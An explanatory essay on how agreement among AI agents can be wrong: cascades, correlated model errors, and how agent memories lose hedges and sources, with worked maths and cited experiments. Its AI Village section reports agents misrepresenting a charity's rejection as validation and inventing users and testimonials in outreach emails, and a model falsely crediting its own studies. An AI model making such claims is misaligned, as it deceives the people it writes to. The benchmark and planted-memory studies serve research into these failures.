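People who follow one another can all make the wrong choice even when each of them reasons perfectly. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, illustrates this with a hundred people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A is slightly more likely to be better (51% to 49%), and everyone has a private tip of equal quality. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A goes first and picks A. The second person infers that tip, which cancels out her own tip for B, so she goes by the 51% and picks A. She would have picked A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. The same is true of everyone after them, and all hundred end up at A although B is almost certainly better.

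*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named this phenomenon an informational cascade. In a cascade, each agent follows the agents before it, and its own evidence no longer affects what it says or does. Its choices therefore give other agents no new information, so without outside disturbance the cascade continues forever, even if the agents are wrong.

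To estimate how often such agreement is wrong, suppose agents take turns giving a verdict on Ben, who is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each agent has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and sees the earlier verdicts but not the clues behind them. When the evidence is tied, an agent follows its own clue, as Banerjee assumes.

Agent 1 follows its clue. So does Agent 2, either because its clue matches Agent 1's verdict or because the two cancel and the tie rule applies. Their verdicts therefore reveal both clues, and there are three possibilities:

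- Both are right, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Two verdicts outweigh any single clue, so Agent 3 follows them and a correct cascade begins.
- Both are wrong, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A wrong cascade begins in the same way.
- They disagree, with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The verdicts cancel, and Agent 3 is in the position Agent 1 was in.

A wrong cascade can begin after the first pair, or after one tied pair, or after two, and so on:

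P(wrong) = 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.09 + 0.42² × 0.09 + … = 0.09 / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.155

If each clue is right with probability p, the chance of a cascade on the wrong answer is (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²), or 15.5% when p is 0.7. At that value of p, the chance that ten agents act without starting a cascade is 0.42⁵, or about 1.3%, so the outcome nearly always depends on the first few clues. Adding a thousand more agents would not lower the error rate.

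Now suppose that 25 agents write down their clues before they see any verdicts, and take a majority vote. The vote goes wrong only if at least 13 of the 25 clues are wrong:

P(wrong) = Σ C(25, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7²⁵⁻ᵏ for k = 13 to 25, which is about 0.017

The same clues mislead a queue of agents in 15.5% of runs and a vote in 1.7%. The rule for breaking ties also matters. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, tied agents toss a coin, which makes Agent 2's verdict a less reliable sign of its clue. By their formula, the wrong cascade then occurs in 24.7% of runs.

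Banerjee shows that a group can do better if the first few members decide without seeing anyone else's choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which later agents see the earlier clues as well as the decisions, so a long enough run of contrary clues eventually reverses a mistake. Seeing the clues should help agents that communicate in sentences, because Ana can tell Carla what she saw. But the advantage disappears if an agent along the way keeps the conclusion, "Ben broke it", and drops the evidence, "Ana saw him walk past".

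Critics of the theory have pointed out that herds disappear from the basic model when people choose an amount instead of yes or no, because a finely graded choice reveals more of the evidence behind it. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, reply that herds return once investors can choose when to act. The criticism still suggests that an agent conveys more information to other agents by saying "60% sure" than by saying "guilty".

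### Averaging the same opinions again and again

Each agent in a cascade speaks once, but agents in a simulated town talk to the same neighbours repeatedly. The usual simple model of such repeated exchanges is DeGroot's (1974). In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions, using weights that stay the same from round to round.

Suppose four agents, Ana, Carla, Dev and Ella, estimate what a new shop window will cost. Ana talks to the other three, who talk only to her. Each agent gives equal weight to its own estimate and to that of each agent it talks to. Ana starts at $180 and the others at $100.

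| Round | Ana | Carla, Dev and Ella (each) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $180 | $100 |
| 1 | $120 | $140 |
| 2 | $135 | $130 |
| 3 | $131.25 | $132.50 |
| Eventually | $132 | $132 |

If the four starting estimates are equally good, the best group estimate is their plain average, $120. Ana reaches it after one round but moves away from it in round 2, when she averages in three estimates of $140 as if they were new, although half the weight in each comes from her own $180. In the final consensus, Ana's starting estimate has a weight of 40% and each of the others has 20%, only because she talks to more agents.

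DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call the underlying mistake persuasion bias, meaning that people fail to account for possible repetition in the information they receive. In their model, a person's influence on the group therefore depends on connections as well as accuracy, and opinions on many separate issues line up along a single left-right spectrum. Experiments with people have often found behaviour closer to this kind of averaging of others' opinions than to the Bayesian ideal.

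Engineers who design networks of sensors and software call the return of Ana's $180 "data incest." *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) describes how an agent's rating can influence other agents' ratings, which then influence the agent itself. This causes bias and overconfidence, and the agents can't easily correct for it because they don't know the layout of the network. A program creates the same problem when it stores each conversation without recording where the information came from.

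But averaging alone doesn't make anyone more extreme. No estimate in the table rises above $180. The DeGroot model can explain why opinions converge and why the best-connected agent has too much influence. A rise in confidence, however, requires agents that treat each repetition as further evidence, like a visitor who multiplies the odds by 4 five times.

### Shared errors without any contact

Agents can also fail to be independent without ever communicating. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. Even if they all discovered the method separately, the probability that a chicken is male when they all call it male is 90%, the same as if only one of them had said so. Simulated agents that run on the same language model may have a similar problem, because they share whatever mistakes the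 model tends to make.

A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, measures how much such overlap costs. Take n agents whose errors all have variance σ², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The error of their average has variance σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n, while the average of m independent agents would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

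m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The value of m is n when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. For values of r in between, m levels off quickly as n grows, because it cannot exceed 1/r. If r is 0.39, nine agents are worth 2.2 independent ones and a hundred are worth 2.5.

That value of r comes from Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, and a majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. In a simulation of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates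 at each level of difficulty, the majority vote was right about 94% of the time.

The unanimous verdicts are the most relevant to agents that agree with one another. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made things worse, raising the correlation to 0.456.

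Some of this correlation may come from the test itself, since the annotators disagreed on many pairs and a minority answer isn't always a mistake. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli estimates that panels of ten humans are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. That comparison favors the humans, because the correct answer was defined as the one most of them gave.

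Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, since some wrong options are tempting to anyone, human or machine. But that doesn't explain the other main finding, that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. All these models are now out of date, but that finding gives little reason to expect their stronger successors to be more independent.

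Evidence conflicts on whether mixing models from different developers helps. In Kohli's main test, models from the same developer were barely more correlated than models from different ones, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for e-commerce data, found a wider gap, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Its panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still beat every individual judge. In that study, adding a new model family was clearly better than adding a new prompt. If the correlation of 0.53 held for a town of 25 agents that all ran on one model and differed only in their character descriptions, the town would be equivalent to 1.8 independent sources, even before the agents communicated with each other.

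### Telling four kinds of agreement apart

Suppose the visitor returns some weeks later and finds that a hundred agents now say Ben broke the window. This could have happened in at least four ways, and an experimenter who can rerun the town can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time.

Agents who all say Ben is guilty may be in a cascade, in which they gave their verdicts in turn and each sensibly deferred to those before it. We can test this by announcing to all of them one new clue in Ben's favour, as strong as each agent's private clue. However many agents have joined the cascade, it rests on only two clues against him, and the announcement cancels one. The next agent whose own clue favours Ben then has equal evidence on both sides, so it goes by its own clue and says he is innocent. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress this fragility, which distinguishes cascades from most other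 explanations of why people act alike.

Conformity is harder to dislodge. Agents conform when agreement itself brings some benefit or deviation brings a penalty, and the longer this continues, the more robust their agreement becomes. A language model needs no wish to fit in, only a trained tendency to go along with what others have said. One small clue will usually change nothing, so the experimenter tests for conformity by telling the next agent, truthfully, that the earlier verdicts came from coin tosses. An agent that was only following the evidence will then stop following those verdicts, while one that still sides with the majority against its own clue is conforming.

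To test for an echo, an experimenter gives two copies of the same agent Ana's remark about Ben. One copy hears it once, from Ana. The other hears it from five neighbours, who each say that it came from Ana and that they know nothing more. Both copies have the same evidence about Ben, so they should be equally confident. If the copy that heard the remark five times is more confident, it has counted one source repeatedly. A cascade doesn't involve this mistake. In the example with 70% clues, an agent that sees two matching verdicts and then a thousand followers should be 84.5% confident before it looks at its own clue, just as if it had seen only the first two verdicts. Echo effects therefore require a counting error, which an agent can easily make when a store holds a false majority, meaning several records that agree only because they come from one source.

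The agreement may also be well founded. Goldman requires that an agent would have had some chance of avoiding the belief if the agent it agrees with had been wrong. It can meet this condition by witnessing the event separately or by checking the other agent's reasons for flaws. Rerunning the town with Ana mistaken would test this. In the rerun, a cat breaks the window and leaves paw prints that any agent can find, but Ana blames Ben. If the other agents have been checking, many of them will contradict her.

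Even a town that passes this test may have fewer independent sources than agents. If a hundred agents run on one model and that model tends to mistake paw prints for scuff marks, they can each inspect the shop separately and all reach the same wrong conclusion. Detecting the shared error requires an observer whose errors have a different origin, and the measurements of correlated errors suggest that a model from another company may not be different enough.

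## How a remark becomes a remembered fact

When five neighbours repeat Ana's remark about Ben to an agent, the agent can avoid counting it five times only if its records still show that all five got it from her. Often the records don't show this, because a remark goes through several rewrites as it is stored and retrieved, and each one can drop who said it, how sure they were or when it was true.

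### Carla's record of the window

Suppose Ana speaks to Carla at nine on Tuesday morning. Carla's program extracts short facts from each conversation, summarises them at night and later generates reflections from the summaries, losing some information at each step.

| Step | Stored text | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Tuesday, 9:00. Ana told Carla: "I saw Ben walk past the shop late last night. He may have broken the window." | Nothing |
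| Extraction | Ben walked past the shop late on Monday and may have broken the window. | Ana's name |
| Summary | Ben broke the shop window on Monday. | The hedge, and what Ana saw |
| Reflection | Ben damages other people's property. | The date and the window |
| Retelling, in Dev's memory | Carla said that Ben damages other people's property. | Any link to Ana |

The last record, Farid's, is the most misleading because it names a speaker again. Farid talked to Ana, so his record names her. Anyone who compares it with Dev's will find two accusers and no sign that one got the story from the other.

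An agent that reads a single record will be too confident in the claim if the record has dropped "may have". Dropping the name "Ana" causes a different problem, because an agent that reads several records can't tell that they all come from her and may count them as a majority.

### Extraction

Many memory products use a language model to extract facts from conversations, and store only those facts. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two such products, mem0 and LangMem. One test message complained about a coffee machine and mentioned in passing that "Alice made admin last Friday". mem0 stored this as a promotion to admin around 19 June 2026, and LangMem stored it as a promotion "last week". Neither record names the person who sent the message, and LangMem's "last week" becomes wrong when an agent reads it in a later week.

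Kwon describes this as turning hedged remarks into confident facts, but the five test messages all state the promotion as fact, so they can't show whether a hedge would be lost. A smaller test, on a memory service called Zep, did include hedged remarks. For twelve invented people, Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a plain fact, but it turned "rumor has it" claims into plain facts for eleven of the twelve. It also dropped the speaker from an attributed claim every time. Zep might therefore keep Ana's "may have", but it would probably drop her name.

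Kwon also measured how the wording of a record affects how an agent acts on it. Five models played an agent that controls access to files, and their memory contained the false claim that Alice is an administrator. When the claim was stated without qualification, each model wrongly granted 81% of requests. Adding that "a user states" it lowered the rate to 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only to 79% for GPT-4o-mini and not at all for the other three. With "probably", the rate fell to between 0% and 40%, depending on the model. "Reportedly" barely helped, as four models still granted 81%. Recording who made a claim can help someone trace it, but these results suggest that this alone won't make the agents that read the record more careful.

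This can cause harm even when no one lies. In four simulated sessions, a user mentioned Alice's promotion, and she later lost the role, but that news never reached the memory. Both products kept the promotion as a plain fact, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. When the same session included the correction, the agent granted none.

These scenarios are constructed, so they don't measure how often such losses happen in practice. The extraction prompt did matter in them, because wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10% when Kwon told the extracting model to preserve hedges and attributions. The extraction prompt in *Belief Memory* (2026) goes further and requires each record to include the participants, the time, a probability and a reference to the dialogue it came from.

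### Summary and reflection

Summaries put more pressure on hedges, because a summariser has to discard something. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two ways. One version put the source and the degree of certainty in brackets after the claim, and the other put them on labelled lines such as "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY". A model then compressed each note, together with seven unrelated ones, into 25 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced these results:

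| In the compressed memory, the claim was | Brackets | Labelled lines |
|---|---|---|
| still qualified | 21% | 44% |
| a bare fact | 28% | 11% |
| absent | 52% | 45% |

Among the claims that survived, more than half of the bracketed ones had become bare facts, compared with a fifth of the labelled ones. Labels also helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, but padding the brackets with extra words helped neither model. A limit of 25 words for eight notes is extreme, so ordinary summaries should lose less. Kwon first tried compressing one short note at a time, but nothing was lost because the output was longer than the original.

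Restoring a qualifier in brackets before the summary may not help either. In a pilot with ten notes, a model restored missing qualifiers in eight, four in brackets and four on labelled lines. All four in brackets were missing from the summary, but three of the four on labelled lines remained. Eight notes are too few to prove anything, but they gave Kwon the idea for the larger experiment.

Reflections leave out details by design, since a general conclusion should apply to more than one event. Smallville's pointers to supporting records only partly solve this problem. In Carla's case, the pointers would lead from "Ben damages other people's property" to a summary that no longer mentions Ana.

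These losses are hard to catch automatically. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) built a checker that compares a stored memory with its source and looks for missing denials, conditions, hedges, speakers and dates. On text that human annotators had marked up, its word lists found 94% of denials but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions. English has many more ways to attribute a statement than to deny one. Memories also gain material. Of 29 bad memories in a blind-labelled sample, 27 contained something the model had made up or inferred, much as Carla's reflection turns one suspicion into a habit.

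### Retelling

The remark can change again when Carla repeats it. Researchers study this with transmission chains, in which each participant receives a text, rewrites it and passes on only the new version. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains from 20 human-written texts, using six models, the newest of which was GPT-4o-mini. Every agent in a chain received the same one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it.

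To find out where the texts were heading, they measured four properties (toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length) and fitted a straight line for each:

value after 50 steps = I + s × value at the start

Differences between the starting texts remain unchanged if the slope s is 1 and disappear if it is 0. For any slope between −1 and 1, running one chain after another brings the value closer to I / (1 − s), which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. Its strength is 1 − |s|. For example, if I is 400 characters and s is 0.2, a text of 1,500 characters comes out at 700 after one chain and 540 after two, while a text of 100 characters comes out at 420 and then 484. Both approach 400 / 0.8 = 500.

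Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. Length had weaker ones, and their position depended on the model. Texts grew shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral. Positivity changed little when agents only rephrased, but ended up higher when they had more freedom. A text's difficulty could stay the same after one rewrite and still change dramatically over a whole chain. In general, looser instructions produced stronger attractors. This is relevant to simulated towns, where nobody instructs Carla to preserve Ana's meaning when she chats with Dev.

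Toxicity here means rude or disrespectful language, so a chain of retellings could make the story about Ben more polite without weakening the accusation. Perez and colleagues did not measure whether hedges, names or facts survived, but they cite earlier chain experiments in which models, like people, favoured information about threats and social life. Gossip about a broken window involves both.

The agents in a chain also have no memory, so each sees only one version of the text. Carla, by contrast, may have stored both Ana's exact words and her own later summary, and retrieval determines which she repeats. This could slow the drift, but it lets several versions of one remark accumulate in the same store. An agent with a memory can also answer long after the conversation, when the other speakers have gone and only its notes remain.

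### Under group pressure, and later from memory

Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, compared these two situations. Their benchmark, ManBench, has 4,838 multiple-choice questions from 20 existing tests, on subjects ranging from anachronisms and common misconceptions to translation errors. For each question, a language model picked the most tempting wrong answer, and a group of agents then argued for it. Thirteen models first answered every question alone and then faced it again in four settings:

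- Group, at once: several agents each made a short case for the wrong answer, and the model had to choose immediately.
- Group, from memory: the model wrote a summary of its memory or reasoning after the discussion. It then answered again, with only that summary to go on.
- Roles, at once: five agents had separate parts. One proposed the wrong answer, one added invented details, one agreed, one spoke as an expert, and one raised doubts and then gave in.
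- Roles, from memory: the same five parts, followed by a summary and a second answer.

The main measure is the "reality shift rate", the share of questions a model had answered correctly alone and then got wrong. The first column below shows the percentage of questions models got wrong when answering alone, and the other four show the reality shift rate, also as a percentage.

| Model | Errors alone | Group, at once | Group, from memory | Roles, at once | Roles, from memory |
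|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6 | 27.4 | 3.0 | 31.0 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5 | 15.5 | 11.3 | 35.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8 | 40.3 | 34.4 | 49.1 | 29.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.9 | 37.9 | 30.3 | 47.4 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.5 | 67.0 | 47.7 | 68.7 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 46.0 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.3 | 69.0 | 52.4 | 65.2 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30.2 | 60.6 | 43.4 | 47.8 | 13.2 |
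| Qwen3-8B | 30.8 | 67.9 | 50.4 | 66.8 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.2 | 53.3 | 21.5 | 49.1 | 19.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32.0 | 53.3 | 49.4 | 63.7 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.1 | 52.6 | 40.1 | 61.6 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6 | 61.7 | 85.1 | 99.5 | 32.1 |

The last column is unreliable. GPT-5 got 17.6% of questions wrong on its own. If the role-playing group later led it to get only 1.7% of its correct answers wrong, its total error rate from memory could be at most 19.0%, but Xu and colleagues report 39.3%. Their figures for this setting conflict in the same way for ten of the thirteen models, though by less than a percentage point for two of the ten. The other three settings don't have this problem.

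In the ordinary group, the median shift rate fell from 53% when models answered at once to 40% when they answered from memory, and only Llama 3.1 8B got worse. The drop more likely came from writing the summary, which gave the model a chance to reason, whereas under pressure it had to answer without adding any other text. In one example, five agents argue that humans have three tails, and the model works through their claims in its notes and concludes that humans have none. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to memory decay, but each summary went straight into the next prompt, so nothing had time to decay. Decay also can't explain why GPT-5 made fewer errors from its notes (13.6%) than it had made alone. A fair comparison would also have models write notes without meeting a group first.

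Knowing the subject gave limited protection. When working alone, models were wrong on only 9.4% of general-knowledge questions, but an ordinary group overturned 48% of their correct answers immediately and 24% when they answered from memory. On specialised subjects, the group overturned 59% and 50% respectively.

Adding agents made a group more persuasive only up to a point. The effect of an ordinary group levelled off at about seven agents. When the agents had roles, the effect peaked at six, and with nine or more the models made fewer errors than they had alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that such a well-coordinated crowd arouses suspicion. But the mix of roles also changed with group size, so the number of agents may not be the only cause.

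In one of its notes, the model credited an answer it had heard only from other agents to studies it had never done. When asked alone what usually kills people with a rare disease that turns muscle into bone, the model correctly answered lung disease. Five agents then argued for septicemia, and the model switched. In its note, it attributed the new answer to "my studies in pathology" and added that this fit what its colleagues had said.

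People can also mistake something they heard for something they saw. Their memories don't carry reliable labels of where they came from, so people infer the source from clues such as vividness, a process called source monitoring. In experiments on the social contagion of memory, a participant secretly working with the researchers "recalls" an object that wasn't in a picture, and others later remember seeing it themselves. The "Mandela effect" in Xu and colleagues' subtitle is a popular name for a false memory that many people share, after the widespread belief that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. Unlike human memory, a program can store the speaker, the time and the exact words, and check them years later. If an agent's record lacks a source, that is usually because of how the memory was designed.

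### Defences against the group

Xu and colleagues tested two prompts as defences. With "cognitive anchoring", the model is told to form its own answer first and treat everything the others say as an unverified claim. With "source scrutiny", it is told to look for persuasive tactics, identify each speaker's role and rate the group's credibility. For GPT-4o in an ordinary group, anchoring cut the immediate shift rate from 46.0% to 17.8%, and source scrutiny cut it to 26.5%. On a separate set of medical questions, GPT-4o-mini's shift rate from memory fell from 29.8% to 14.8% with anchoring and 15.4% with source scrutiny.

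Some of that improvement may come from plain distrust. The source scrutiny prompt tells the model to assume that a group may be trying to persuade it and to treat a perfectly coordinated consensus as a bad sign. In this benchmark, the group is always wrong, so a model that ignored everyone would do very well.

In fine-tuning experiments, training Llama 3.1 8B only on examples of resisting false claims cut its immediate shift rate with the role-playing group from 99.5% to 18.2%. But the model then abandoned 38.5% of the answers it had got right alone, even when the other agents argued for those answers. Adding examples in which the group was helpful reduced that figure to 1.1%, while the shift rate against the misleading group was 21.5%. The 74.4% average reduction that Xu and colleagues highlight also comes from this balanced training, according to their conference slides.

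Neither prompt would help Dev much in working out who broke the window. He has no prior knowledge to anchor to, and he can scrutinize only the speakers his record still mentions. An agent may therefore be easier to mislead about events in its own world than about the textbook facts in ManBench.

### Two cases from AI Village

AI Village is a long-running public experiment in which agents built on models from several companies pursue shared goals, each with its own computer and memory file. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how the files work. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary, which may keep a conclusion but lose the doubts that came with it.

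In one case, four agents were organising an event in San Francisco when OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, o3 told Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file named after it. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts. Several users told them the list had never existed. AI Digest, which runs the project, calls the episode a collective hallucination that had spread through the agents' memories.

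The second case began with a real event. Claude Opus 4.1 had built a tool that checks whether people are eligible for benefits, and emailed charities about it, as did several other Claude agents. Heifer International sent separate rejections to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* traces what happened next. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal "shows they read and reviewed our tool", and told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and that this was "social proof". Kozobarich adds that this claim then went into memory as something to include in all future outreach. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool, and later emails claimed that Heifer's teams were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

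Opus 4.1 had the evidence to stop this, because every prompt included its memory file, which contained both the rejection it had received and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof. Opus 4.1 still wrote to people that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. Keeping the original record was not enough because the agent never reconciled it with the newer one.

Memory probably explains only part of the exaggeration. The same agents later promoted a puzzle game, this time without first receiving a misleading claim from a colleague. According to AI Village, most described the game accurately at first, but within five to ten emails they were inventing users, and one made up testimonials from teachers.

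## How retrieval and writing reinforce each other

When Opus 4.1 repeated the story that Heifer had validated its tool, the original rejection was in its prompt. Many agents, however, retrieve only a few records at a time, so copies of a claim can crowd out the record that contradicts it. If the agent then writes down what it read, it adds another copy to the store, and the next retrieval may be even more lopsided.

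### Crowding out

Suppose the notice board in Ana's town holds five records about the broken window. An agent asks who broke it, and the program retrieves the three records most similar to the question. The similarity scores in this example are invented.

| Record on the board | Similarity to "Who broke the shop window?" |
|---|---|
| Ben broke the shop window. | 0.91 |
| Carla said that Ben broke the window of the shop. | 0.88 |
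| It was Ben who broke the shop's window. | 0.87 |
| Ben smashed the shop window on Monday. | 0.84 |
| Ella found a cat's paw prints on the glass. | 0.62 |

All three retrieved records accuse Ben, so the agent has no reason to mention a cat. The record of the paw prints is still on the board, but the program would have to retrieve five records to reach it. Restatements have an advantage in retrieval because agents often write them in reply to a question and reuse its words, while an agent recording what it saw doesn't know what anyone will ask later.

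Crowding out also happens in working software. *MemX* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI assistants, tested stores of up to 1,014 records and found that the top five results for questions about procedures were all variants of one topic. The system therefore returns only one record from any set with identical text, and only one for each combination of type and tags. However, the tag rule would hide the paw prints if they had the same tags as an accusation. Copies also build up when agents can add records but not edit them. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested this in a memory pool shared by several users' agents and found more overlapping entries and lower task scores. *NEAR* (2026) warns that even without copies, records about the same people or events can outrank the one that answers the question.

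In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading or writing causes the problem. They planted a wrong answer to each of 190 questions in four memory systems, including mem0 and LangMem, along with a few irrelevant records. They tested each question in three versions. In the first, the program only stored the wrong answer once. In the second, it also retrieved the answer six times. In the third, it also wrote a restatement after each of the six retrievals. They then added one record with the verified answer to every version, and a model answered the question from at most five retrieved records.

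To measure how much of the retrieved list the wrong answer occupied, they used a density that gives more weight to higher ranks:

density = Σ wᵣbᵣsᵣ / Σ wᵣ, with wᵣ = 1/log₂(r + 1)

Here r is a record's rank, b is 1 if the record descends from the planted answer and 0 if it doesn't, and s is its similarity to that answer. A single planted record at the top of a list of four has a density of 1/(1 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43) = 0.39. If copies fill the whole list, the density is close to 1. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the answering model, the results were:

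| | Stored once, or also read six times | Read and written back six times |
|---|---|---|
| Density before the correction | 0.39–0.40 | 0.93 |
| Correction among the retrieved records | 100% | 69–80% |
| Final answer correct | 98% | 64–68% |
| Final answer repeats the planted one | 0% | 20–23% |

After the writing stopped, reading alone hardly changed the copies' advantage over 30 further searches. In one case, a user asked what their surname had been before they changed it. The correct answer, Johnson, was in the correction, but all five retrieved records contained the planted answer, "20", and the model gave that answer. The model could also answer wrongly when it did retrieve the correction. Asked when Caroline had a picnic, it retrieved the correction first, followed by four copies of the wrong date, and still gave the wrong date.

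However, the benchmark forced all six restatements, and each repeated the planted answer almost word for word. The experiment therefore shows what write-back can do to a store, but not how often an agent would write such copies on its own.

### A store that copies one record at a time

A simple model illustrates how a store changes when agents keep copying from it, though it leaves out most of what real agents do. In the model, every record about the window is either true or false, and nobody deletes any. Agents retrieve records at random, restate them without judging them, and add every restatement to the store.

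Suppose a memory store starts with one true record ("a cat broke the window") and one false one ("Ben broke the window"). At each step, an agent retrieves one record at random and stores a copy. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, after the process of drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour. If a share x of the records is false, the next copy is false with probability x, so on average the share doesn't change.

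Chance still moves it, especially at the start. The probability that the first three copies are all false is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

and the store then holds four accusations and one mention of the cat. Each later copy moves the share less, because it joins a larger store. As *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* explains, the share always settles down, but at a level that differs from run to run. With one record of each kind at the start, every final level is equally likely, so one run in ten ends with more than 90% false records. With ten of each kind, about two-thirds of runs end between 39% and 61%. Early accidents therefore matter most when the store is nearly empty.

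### A store that follows the majority

Now suppose that an agent retrieves three records and restates whatever most of them say. To keep the arithmetic simple, the draws are independent, so the same record can come up twice. The new record is false if two or three of the draws are false, which has probability

f(x) = 3x²(1 − x) + x³ = 3x² − 2x³

If 60% of the store is false, 64.8% of new records will be. If 40% is false, only 35.2% will be. The gap between the new records and the existing ones is

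f(x) − x = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

which is positive above one half and negative below it. The majority therefore tends to grow, whichever side it is on. An evenly split store doesn't stay balanced, because any chance deviation feeds on itself. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* works through this case and concludes that the share goes to 0 or 1 with probability 1.

That can take a very long time. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, reviews models of this kind and gives an equation for their typical path. For a store of n records, it is

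dx/dn = (f(x) − x)/n

Solving it for the majority rule shows that (2x − 1)²/(x(1 − x)) grows in proportion to n, where x is the false share of the store and n is the number of records. This quantity is 0.167 when x is 60% and 7.11 when x is 90%, so the store must grow about 43-fold for the false share to rise from 60% to 90%. If 60 of the first 100 records are false, the share reaches 90% at around 4,300 records. A town whose agents write a few dozen records in a week may never get close to the end state.

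This can happen even if agents don't always follow the majority. Suppose they restate the majority view with probability p and otherwise write the opposite. Franchini shows that if p is above 5/6, the store still ends up with most of its records on one side, but a minority remains on the other. At p = 0.9, about 85% of the records end up on one side. Below 5/6, the store returns to an even split.

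### How many fresh observations it takes

Agents in a town can also look at the shop for themselves. Let a fraction q of new records be fresh observations that are always true, while the rest restate the majority of three. A new record is then false with probability

(1 − q)(3x² − 2x³)

False records can keep their share only if this is at least x. Dividing by x gives the condition

(1 − q)(3x − 2x²) ≥ 1

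The term 3x − 2x² is largest at x = 3/4, where it equals 9/8. False records can therefore persist only if (1 − q) × 9/8 ≥ 1, which means q ≤ 1/9. If more than one new record in nine is a fresh true observation, the false share falls to zero from any starting point.

With fewer fresh observations, the outcome usually depends on where the store starts. Solving for the points where the share stays constant gives these values:

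| New records that are fresh and true | False share above which the falsehood takes hold | False share it then settles at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% |
| 5% | 56% | 94% |
| 10% | 67% | 83% |
| More than 11.1% | None | 0% |

A store that passes the threshold can still recover slowly. If 20% of new records are fresh and true, a store that is 95% false must grow about 170-fold before the false share falls to half. With no restatements, it would only have to roughly double.

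A filter on new records helps less than fresh observations do. Franchini models a memory that accepts false candidates with probability α and true ones with probability t. If a candidate is false with probability p, the next record that gets in is false with probability

αp / (αp + t(1 − p))

Suppose that agents restate the majority claim among three retrieved records and make no fresh observations. A filter that admits false claims half as often as true ones raises the tipping point from 50% to 78% false records. But a store that is already entirely false stays that way, because the agents have no true record to restate.

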